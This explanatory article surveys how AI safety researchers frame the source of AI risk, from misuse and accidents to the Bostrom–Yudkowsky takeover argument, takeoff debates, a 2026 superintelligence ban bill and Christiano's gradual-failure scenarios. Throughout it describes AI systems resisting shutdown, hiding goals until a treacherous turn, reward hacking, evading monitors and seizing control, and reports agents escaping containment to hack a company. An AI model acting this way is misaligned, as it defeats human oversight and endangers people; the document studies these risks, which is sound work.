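# Where AI safety researchers have located the main danger: misuse, accidents, internal deployment and takeover

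## What "the source of AI risk" can mean

AI safety research tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that would match or outdo skilled people at most kinds of mental work. Researchers have identified different sources of the main danger from such systems. Some fear the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than any person. Others point to faults in systems that millions of people rely on, or to hackers and terrorists who obtain a capable model. A growing number worry about AI that a company uses internally before releasing it. One person can hold several of these views at once.

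The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about words. "The source of the risk" can mean the person or system that causes the harm, the place where the model was running, or the disaster that results. Two researchers who name different sources may be answering different questions.

### The AI safety community and the life of a model

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, laboratory staff, evaluators (people who test models for dangerous abilities), policy analysts and forum writers who work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a sociological study, traces it to the early 2000s. Its founding ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, and from the study of threats to humanity's existence.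 Members meet on shared web forums and work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas spread well beyond the forums. Observers often contrast them with a separate "AI ethics" community, which concentrates on harms AI already causes.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. They quote an influential 2016 research agenda that confined the field to unintended harm from badly designed systems. That definition excludes a terrorist's effective use of a well-designed model, so anyone who adopts it has already assumed that the danger lies in bad design. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rather include all work that aims to reduce harm from AI, whether it concerns bias, privacy or terrorism, and they regret that the field tends to describe itself only in terms of catastrophe.

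A model goes through several stages, and much of the later argument depends on which stage people have in mind. The developer first trains the model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Next comes internal deployment, when the model is used only within the organisation that developed it, for example to write code or do AI research. The developer may then release it to a limited group of vetted customers. In public deployment, the developer makes it available to customers generally or to anyone. These stages overlap because companies keep retraining and updating models after release.

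Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its *public* release. The developer's staff may already have been using the model for some time by then. The internal-public gap is the difference in ability between a developer's best internal model and the best one the public can use. This gap matters more to people who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and ability grows very fast, because the systems doing that work would be used inside the developer. Large developers also publish a frontier safety policy, a set of rules that ties safeguards to the abilities of their most advanced models.

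### Cause, place and outcome

A threat model specifies how an AI system could lead to serious harm, including who or what acts, with what access, and where. Common labels such as "misuse", "accident", "internal deployment" and "takeover" each cover one part of a threat model.

Misuse, accident and misalignment are causes. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. An accident is unintended harm from a system behaving in ways its designers did not want. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, and it counts as a kind of accident in the older two-way split between accident and misuse. Internal and public deployment are places where a system is used. AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes.

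Take a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It could do harm by at least five routes.

| Route | Cause | Place | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer uses it to break into a hospital's network | Misuse | Limited or public release | The hospital loses its records |
| A thief copies the weights and strips out the safeguards | Misuse | Wherever the weights are stored, released or not | Attacks that the developer cannot see or stop |
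| An employee turns it on rivals or officials | Misuse | Internal deployment | A few people gain secret power over others |
| A tester types the wrong address and the model attacks a live system | Accident | Any stage of use | A power cut |
| The model has acquired an unintended goal and uses a flaw to get past its monitors | Misalignment | Training, internal use or after release | Anything from a spoiled experiment to AI takeover |

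A safeguard against one source of danger can do little against another. Teaching the model to refuse criminal requests helps against the customer but does little against the thief, who can retrain the stolen copy until it stops refusing. Tests just before release come too late to stop the employee, or to catch an unintended goal that affects the model's behavior earlier. The evaluation group METR made the last point in a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which said that such testing does nothing to catch a system that misbehaves during training or internal use. The outcome column is the least precise, because "misuse" could describe a stolen model that brings down one company or a whole country's payment system.

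Other authors have drawn grids like this one. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) crossed malicious and unintentional causes with the stages before and after deployment. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built a much larger one, *The AI Risk Repository*, which by March 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They coded each risk, where its description allowed, by who or what causes it, whether the result is intended, and when it occurs. The frameworks attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. They placed 62% of the risks after deployment and 13% before.

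Those percentages count entries in lists, and Slattery and colleagues say the database does not capture how likely or severe any risk is. They also concede that many harms come from people and systems interacting, which a choice between "human" and "AI" simplifies. Their timing categories have no obvious place for a model that has finished training but is used only by its developer's staff, because it is "deployed" in one sense and "pre-deployment" in another.

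### From two causes to four

By 2019, dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse had become the usual way to introduce the subject. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division is useful but too narrow, because both categories focus on the last step in a chain of events, either the person who abused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. Policymakers then focus on that step too, with ethical guidelines, bans on plainly dangerous tools and punishment for culprits.

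Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third category, structural risk, which is harm that comes from how AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single culprit or faulty system. Someone who thinks about misuse asks what would have happened if the malicious person had lacked the motive or access, and someone who thinks about accidents asks what would have happened if the engineer had been more careful. In a structural case, changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk roughly the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

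AI can create danger by changing the situation people are in, even if no AI system fails and nobody misuses one. For example, if better data processing let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressed to strike early in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is. They draw a parallel with the rigid railway timetables that they say helped to bring on the First World War, but historians disagree about whether the timetables had that effect.

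Existing pressures can also shape AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is an Uber self-driving car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The death was an accident by the counterfactual test, since one engineer could have prevented it by leaving the brake on. The structural claim is that another team under the same pressures would probably make a similar trade-off. For that reason, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted historians and social scientists in AI policy, and more work on shared norms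 and institutions.

Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, and co-wrote with many others *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper sorts risks into four areas by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because a hostile human and a hostile AI system call for different defences. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system *knowingly* causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake is harm from a short run of outputs whose consequences the system did not know about. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, where fixing one person's conduct or one system's alignment or safety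 controls would not have prevented the harm.

The word "knowingly" has a technical meaning here. A system counts as knowing the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the model or its training, so that the model could in principle predict it, even if it could not put it into words. A model that rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority is therefore misaligned, even if it is not plotting anything. A joke about death that reaches a user at a funeral is a mistake, because nobody had told the system about the funeral. This definition of misalignment is broader than the usual one, in which an AI system has goals of its own.

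The rest of DeepMind's plan follows from this sorting. To counter misuse, the developer keeps dangerous abilities away from bad actors by guarding the weights, restricting access and monitoring users. To counter misalignment, it tries to supervise training well enough to produce a model with the intended goals, then treats the finished model as an "untrusted insider", limiting its permissions and watching its actions. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering already handles them fairly well, and structural risks because they are a bigger category that a single developer can do much less about. That scope is reasonable for a company's technical plan, but it isn't evidence that structural risks are small.

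The definitions of misuse and misalignment both measure harm against what the developer intends, so, read literally, neither covers a developer whose own leaders direct the model to do harm. In the flaw-finding example, an employee who attacks a rival against company rules is misusing the model, but an employee who does it on the chief executive's orders fits neither definition. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, avoids this problem by listing the concentration of power among a few people as a separate family of bad scenarios, alongside misuse and misalignment.

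Shah and colleagues say that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything. As an example of overlap, they describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. Real events can be just as hard to classify, as was an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

### Objections to the labels

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (January 2023), the machine learning researcher David Krueger asked colleagues to stop dividing the risk into accidents and misuse without heavy caveats. "X-risk" means existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably final. Krueger thought that most of it was structural, "like climate change". He argued that calling a catastrophe an accident excuses people who should have known better, some of whom certainly did, and that calling it misuse suggests a villain who wants to destroy the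 world, which almost nobody does. In his view, most people are just somewhat selfish and will accept a little extra risk to everyone in return for a large gain to themselves.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied to the post that people are often blamed for accidents. The United States government called its inquiry into Three Mile Island a commission on the "accident" there, and the commission assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of DeepMind's paper, observed that Boeing was blamed for the 737 MAX accidents, while "structural" sounds more like nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a fair point, but he still worried that "accident" leads people to think developers need only take more care, when competition will keep pushing them to take less.

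Byrnes had a practical reason for keeping some version of the distinction. Newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that someone would use it to do so, and he found that they kept assuming this however often he corrected them. A term for "the people who switched it on did not want this" is therefore useful. But he conceded the main point, that the two labels describe extinction risk poorly. If two countries fight a war with AGI on both sides and humanity dies in the crossfire, neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes what happened. Krueger's complaint therefore refutes the claim that the two labels cover everything, but it is weaker against the labels themselves. Taking the complaint seriously would shift attention from careful engineering to regulation and agreements between competitors, including agreements not to build certain systems.

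In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk that drew on research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) challenged a different distinction, the one between misuse and misalignment. He started from the shift from AI tools to AI agents. A person misuses an agent by telling it to do something harmful on its own. After that first step, events look much as they would if the agent had acted unprompted.

Ngo argued that the technical work is largely the same as well. Monitoring a model requires many of the same tools as monitoring its users. A model that behaves well until some cue switches it to a hidden goal is hard to detect for the same reasons as a model that an attacker has given a secret trigger. Hidden messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, the inputs people craft to get a model past its safeguards, because both are inputs that lead a model to do something bad.

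Ngo thought the size of an actor mattered more for governance than its nature. Openly published models look dangerous if terrorists are the ones building bioweapons, but they may help the defence if states are, since states will have capable AI whatever anyone publishes. Similarly, a misaligned model on a single server poses a different problem from one running throughout a major military. Ngo therefore proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately, and proposed sorting these coalitions by size, regardless of who inside them is in charge.

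Setting aside the first step, as Ngo would, works best once an attack is under way. A hospital's security team can shut out an intruder without knowing whether a person or a program gave the order. It works less well for prevention, because the first step is often the easiest one to block. Identity checks, for example, may keep a criminal from becoming a customer, but they have no effect on a model with its own goal. *Alignment is not all you need* sketches one way a reader might match responses to the labels. On this view, existing measures, such as those that stop bioterrorists today, and a more resilient society would deal with most misuse, whereas researchers are still unsure how to solve misalignment after years of work.

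The remedies can also conflict. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI system that faithfully does what its user wants is also more useful to someone who wants to do something terrible. Describing this tradeoff requires distinguishing misuse from misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and some of their recommendations, such as making models robust and limiting what an untrusted model can do, would help against both dangers. Their view on this last point is close to Ngo's.

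Ngo's question about size still arises for people who keep the old labels. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* uses those labels throughout, yet finds that the hardest choices are between control, which means keeping advanced AI in a few trusted hands, and distribution, which means spreading it widely. If only a government and a handful of firms may use the flaw-finding model, it becomes harder to get for criminals, but also for the hospital that needs to find its own flaws. The few who have the model also gain an advantage over everyone else.

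## Takeover by the first project to build a superintelligence

From the early 2000s to about 2015, most people who worried about an AI catastrophe pictured a single project building a machine that could improve itself. The machine would quickly become more capable than the rest of the world combined and take control in pursuit of a goal that nobody had meant to give it. In this scenario, misalignment leads to an AI takeover from the developer's own computers, even if the machine is never released to customers or misused by criminals.

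The root idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and was hopeful about it. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

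Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, spent his career on that proviso. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recount that he founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in 2000 to build a safe advanced AI, and that it later turned to studying the dangers instead. In his "default scenario" of those years, the first self-modifying AI to surpass humans would potentially have "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He circulated a draft of a longer treatment (Yudkowsky, 2006), which opens by warning that people conclude too early that they understand AI. It appeared in 2008 as a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then gave the argument its fullest form in *Superintelligence* (2014).

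### How one machine could take control

The argument starts with how quickly an AI could improve itself. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on how many further fissions each fission causes. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 more, the series ends after about 1,700 improvements. At 1.0006 it could continue indefinitely, though an engineer watching the early steps could hardly tell the two systems apart.

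Bostrom put the point as a formula, dI/dt = O/R. The rate at which a system's intelligence (I) grows equals the skilled effort put into improving it (O) divided by how hard it is to improve (R, which he called recalcitrance). While people do the work, effort grows slowly. Past a certain point the system does most of the work itself, so effort becomes proportional to its intelligence (O = cI, where c is a constant). If R stays fixed, intelligence then grows exponentially. If R falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. But if R rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate and there is no explosion.

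Good's reasoning covers only the effort. The difficulty is at least half of the question, and nobody knew how it would change. Bostrom thought the "takeoff", the climb from roughly human ability to superintelligence, would more probably take between minutes and a few years, but he granted that it could take decades.

Faster AI progress turns a small lead in time into a larger lead in ability. If two projects follow the same path six months apart and ability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19% ahead. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. If the whole process takes a week, the leader finishes before its rival begins. Bostrom called the result a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources big enough to allow complete world domination. The United States had something like this lead in 1945, four years before the first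 Soviet atomic test, and did not use it to rule the world. Bostrom argued that doubt, divided opinion and moral rules restrain human governments, and that an AI might have fewer such restraints.

Bostrom's explanation of why a machine might seek to dominate has two parts. The first is his "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The second is that most goals give a system reasons to pursue the same few subgoals, a pattern he named instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had already listed several of these subgoals, including staying in operation, resisting changes to one's goal, and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal can produce this pattern. Burden et al. retell Bostrom's example of an AI whose task is to make one million paperclips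 and then stop. Because it can never be certain of its count, it has a reason to keep recounting, and in the extreme to turn the whole planet into counting equipment.

An off switch is harder to add than it looks. Burden et al. describe work by Nate Soares, later MIRI's president, and colleagues on an AI that assigns a value to every outcome, including its own shutdown. The AI resists shutdown if it values it too little, and provokes its overseers into pressing the button if it values it too much. If the designers balance the values so that the AI is indifferent, it has a reason to gamble and to force a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly.

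All of this assumes that the AI is an expected-utility maximiser, a system that scores possible outcomes and always picks the action with the best average score. Burden et al. point out that people are generally intelligent without behaving that way, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligence would. The objection is serious because, although it is fairly safe to say that most goals would give such a maximiser reasons to seek power, it does not follow that the AI systems people build will be maximisers.

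The last step of the argument is that testing might fail to reveal the danger. A project could keep its AI in a sealed environment and release it only if it was helpful and cooperative. Bostrom replied that an AI with an unwanted goal would also be helpful and cooperative, because good behaviour would get it released. He used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system, having behaved well while it was weak, strikes because it is now strong enough to win. He also imagined how the years before might look. Smarter driverless cars would crash less often and smarter robots would hurt fewer people, so everyone would reasonably conclude that more intelligence means more safety. That record would be accurate, but it would not show whether an AI strong enough to take over was safe.

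An AI might try to deceive its developers before it is good at deception, and they might catch it. How likely this is again depends on how fast the AI improves. If it went from clumsy to expert over a weekend, its developers would have little time to notice the clumsy attempts.

If the steps of this argument are correct, the danger arises inside the project, before the developer has a product to sell. The machine would improve itself, hide its aims and gain its lead on the developer's own hardware, perhaps within days. A regulator who inspects products would be too late to prevent a takeover.

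### Sudden or gradual?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against the idea of a sudden local jump in a long exchange with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in late 2008. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), "foom" being their word for the explosion. Hanson thought machines might one day make the world economy double in weeks, but he doubted that one team's machine, starting small, could outgrow everyone else. He argued that farming and industry each sped up growth enormously without letting their inventors conquer the world, because ideas leak, rivals copy and people trade. He also thought that ability comes mostly from a large store of separate skills and facts, which a lone project would have to build up slowly or buy from others.

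Yudkowsky replied by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain has much the same design as a chimpanzee's and is about three times the size, yet only humans have been to the Moon. He concluded that a few changes to a general design can have enormous effects. He added that an AI could copy itself and rewrite its own workings, which no firm or farming village could do.

In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as support for his view. This DeepMind program learned the board game Go from its rules alone, without centuries of human Go knowledge, and within three days was beating the version that had defeated a world champion. Hanson replied that Go is a single narrow task and that the dispute concerned broad ability. Language models have since supported parts of both views. One fairly simple method produced a wide range of skills, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but it needed an immense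 amount of human writing. Competitors have usually matched each other's models within months, so Hanson has so far been closer to right about whether the leading project would pull far ahead of the others.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case for gradual takeoff in a February 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve four years of growth averaging 19% a year, and then a year of 100% growth, whereas at 3% a year output takes about 23 years to double.

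Christiano reasoned that many people are trying to build useful AI and will use whatever works. Before anyone has an AI that is superb at improving AI, somebody will have a mediocre one that is already speeding up research and earning money. By the time the superb system arrives, slightly worse systems will have changed the world, and its advantage over them will be small. Christiano also responded to the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution never selected them for science or engineering, he argued, so a small change could release a large ability that had gone unused. AI developers do select for useful abilities, so he expected them to get the gains gradually.

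In conversations that MIRI published in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that regulation and habit could keep AI out of most of the economy until very late, so the four-year doubling might never come. He also thought that smooth trends are easier to find in hindsight than to use for predicting when a particular ability will appear. He and Christiano looked for something to bet on and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he had thought the result only about twice as likely as Christiano had, so it shifts the odds between their views only by a factor of about two.

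More direct evidence has come from inside the companies. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research and development. This is the feedback Good described, but its pace is closer to what Christiano described than to a machine transforming itself in a week.

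A gradual takeoff weakens the older argument because rivals stay close enough to resist and developers have more time to catch an AI that is bad at lying. It does not reduce the worry about the AI's goals, and a company could still pull ahead late, once AI does most of its research, as in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. But much of the older argument depended on a sudden jump in capability, as Tom Adamczewski observed in a 2019 study of how the arguments changed.

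### Solve the problem first

If the first superintelligence takes control of everything, making that one safe is enough, and nobody has to police later ones. This explains why early policy advice focused far more on research than on law. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky was wary of plans that fail if a single country or laboratory refuses to join, such as a worldwide ban on AI research. He preferred work that a small group could do by itself.

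So the small group did technical work long before there was any system to try it on. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design features he thought would produce a benevolent AI. A later proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", would have an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. Burden et al. note that the proposal didn't specify how much agreement would be enough. In 2010, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the Singularity Institute's activities as research, education and conferences. Hanson argued in 2017 that even this was premature, and that without a sudden takeoff it would be better to save the money until people could see what the dangerous systems looked like.

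Researchers also worried about publishing, since an insight that helps a careful team also helps a careless one. In 2018 MIRI said it would keep new research private by default. In its charter, issued the same year, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, had supplied some theory for this. In its model, each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the fastest team builds the AI. More teams and more hostility between them can make disaster more likely. The paper also reports the surprising result that the danger grows as the teams know more about one another's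 abilities.

Some people wanted the government involved. Elon Musk, who had praised Bostrom's book, was suggesting regulatory oversight by late 2014. But an open letter that thousands of researchers signed in early 2015 asked mainly for more research.

The advice had the awkward side effect of giving a reason to start a project to anyone who believed that the first one would decide the future and who trusted themselves more than their rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind to get funding and had been critical in the decision to found OpenAI.

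### From research to a halt

By then Yudkowsky had given up on solving the problem in time. In March 2023 he wrote in *Time* magazine calling for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs, and in January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. In September 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which presented the takeover argument to a general audience.

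Engineers now build AI models by adjusting their weights until their behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the resulting drives will match the training only loosely. They compare this to evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes but produced a species that invented contraception and sugar-free sweeteners. In their book's central story, a company runs a new model overnight on hard mathematics problems, and the model starts planning against its makers during that run, before its release.

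The argument relies less on a sudden intelligence explosion than it used to. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that people can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that those methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Clara Collier, reviewing their book in *Asterisk* magazine, thought this argument still requires a large jump in capability between the two. If each system is only slightly stronger than the last, lessons from one should mostly carry over to the next. Christiano made the same objection, and the book does not refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares's best answer is that even if progress is gradual, mistakes become fatal past some point, and nobody can say where that point is.

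They propose an international treaty, though Yudkowsky had once distrusted plans that needed everyone to join. The treaty would put advanced computing chips under international monitoring and limit how many anyone could hold outside it, possibly to as few as eight of the best 2024 chips. They would also outlaw publishing research into more powerful AI methods and, as a last resort, have states destroy a rogue data centre by force.

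### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A milder version reached the United States Congress a year later. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders's announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

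Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill counts an AI as superintelligence if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline by Sanders and Casar from before the full text came out, set a lower threshold that included systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks.

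According to Reason, the proposed ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a prohibited system, whether internally or externally. It would also cover any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

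A separate pause would stop work on systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations, a level that GPT-4 had passed in 2023 by most estimates. Stan reports that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place, after which companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, they would have to file plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Penalties would run up to 20 years in prison.

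Del Schlangen objected in the Reason piece that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. For anyone who accepts the treacherous turn, that is a reason to support the ban, because a law that waits for the harm would come too late. Schlangen's complaint about scope is harder to answer. A precursor is anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. Taken together, these statements imply that the bill would outlaw products that companies now sell.

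Other critics disliked the whole approach. The president of the Washington think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would hold back medical and economic progress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted something more measured. But *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that employees at leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff.

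Sanders's argument does not depend on every premise in Bostrom's book. In a Senate speech on December 2, he said that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will hold both chambers. To become law, it would need either the signature of President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI, which he thinks might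 attract some Republicans. The full bill uses that term once, without defining it.

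## Accidents and gradual failure in widely used systems

While the takeover debate went on, other researchers looked for danger in programs that companies were already selling or would soon sell. These programs use machine learning, which means they learn their behaviour from data or by trial and error. They can do harm without being superintelligent and without anyone intending it.

### The cleaning robot

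*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is the best-known statement of this approach. Six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote it, including Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who later made the case for gradual takeoff. They traced accidents to poor design, where somebody builds and deploys a system to do a particular task and it causes harm they didn't expect.

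"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that tidies an office to illustrate five research problems. Two of these arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. One is negative side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way, because its objective doesn't mention vases. The other is reward hacking. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera.

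A third problem, scalable oversight, arises when the designer knows the right objective but cannot practically check it often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and set aside lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object it finds. The last two problems come from the learning process. Safe exploration aims to let the robot experiment with mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Distributional shift occurs when conditions differ from those in training, so behavior that was fine in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

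These problems are harder to solve than the simple example suggests. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise a robot for the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the world's current state and its starting state, but the robot would then also resist changes made by everyone else. The designer could instead compare the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define for a robot holding a heavy box, since it might drop the box if it stopped acting.

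Another idea is to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings, as measured by a quantity from information theory called empowerment. This is roughly the amount of information that the robot's choice of actions can carry about what happens next. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot either presses it or doesn't. The penalty could even lead the robot to smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

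This framing of safety suited mainstream machine-learning research. Amodei and colleagues wrote that extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that researchers could discuss accidents usefully without them. A researcher could work on any of the five problems without a view on whether superintelligence was coming. Some of the problems already had a technical literature, and the paper suggested experiments for all of them. Companies also had a commercial reason to care, since a robot that breaks things is hard to sell.

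The paper did not reject the older worry about machines like Bostrom's paperclip maker, which also follows a badly written objective but has far more power. Amodei and colleagues expected accidents to matter more as systems learned by trial and error, worked in more complex settings and acted with less supervision. This view supports research on robustness, as well as the testing and engineering standards that other industries use.

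An accident in this sense involves a designer, a purpose and a recognisable failure, so the term excludes harm that builds up across many systems that each do roughly what their owners asked. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a later survey of the field that widened "safety" to cover monitoring and systemic effects.

### Failure without a single culprit

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described two routes to catastrophe that he expected to interact. He argued that catastrophe would probably not come from a single malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise.

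The first route starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that matter. Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep whatever works, and a machine can do this better by trying millions. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would be good for the country is harder to do by trial and error, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, police forces can prevent crime or merely reduce *reported* crime, and machine learning makes it far easier to reduce reported crime.

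In *What failure looks like*, people correct bad measures for a while. Eventually the economy and government become so complicated that people can correct them only through more machine trial and error, which needs its own measurable target. Police systems create a false sense of security and suppress complaints. Investors think they are influencing the world, but their advisers are manipulating them. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer.

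This half of the argument starts plausibly, since institutions have always pursued bad targets, but it is hard to test. Christiano conceded that in the short term these forces would look much like corporate lobbying. They would lead to a permanent loss of human control only if people failed to fix the problem for decades.

In the second route, training selects programs that seek influence. Training searches through an enormous number of possible programs and keeps those that score well. A program that sought influence would score well too, because a good score is a way to get influence. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such programs. It might be common, because a wide range of goals favour seeking influence, as Bostrom had argued, while few match what the designers wanted. But training changes a program little by little, so the program might be roughly on the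 right track before it is clever enough to fake good behaviour. He still found influence-seeking "very plausible" by default.

Testing whether systems seem nice would favour those best at seeming nice. These systems could do useful work for years, with an occasional scandal such as an automated company stealing money. They would turn on people once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once, perhaps during a war or natural disaster. This could also happen quietly, with generals finding that their automated forces ignore an order. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it happens across a whole economy instead of in a sealed laboratory.

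In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano said people could not go back once AI systems were doing the world's work. He compared these systems to 100 billion employees. Humans would have no other way to get the work done, and the systems together would be powerful enough to stop people from going back.

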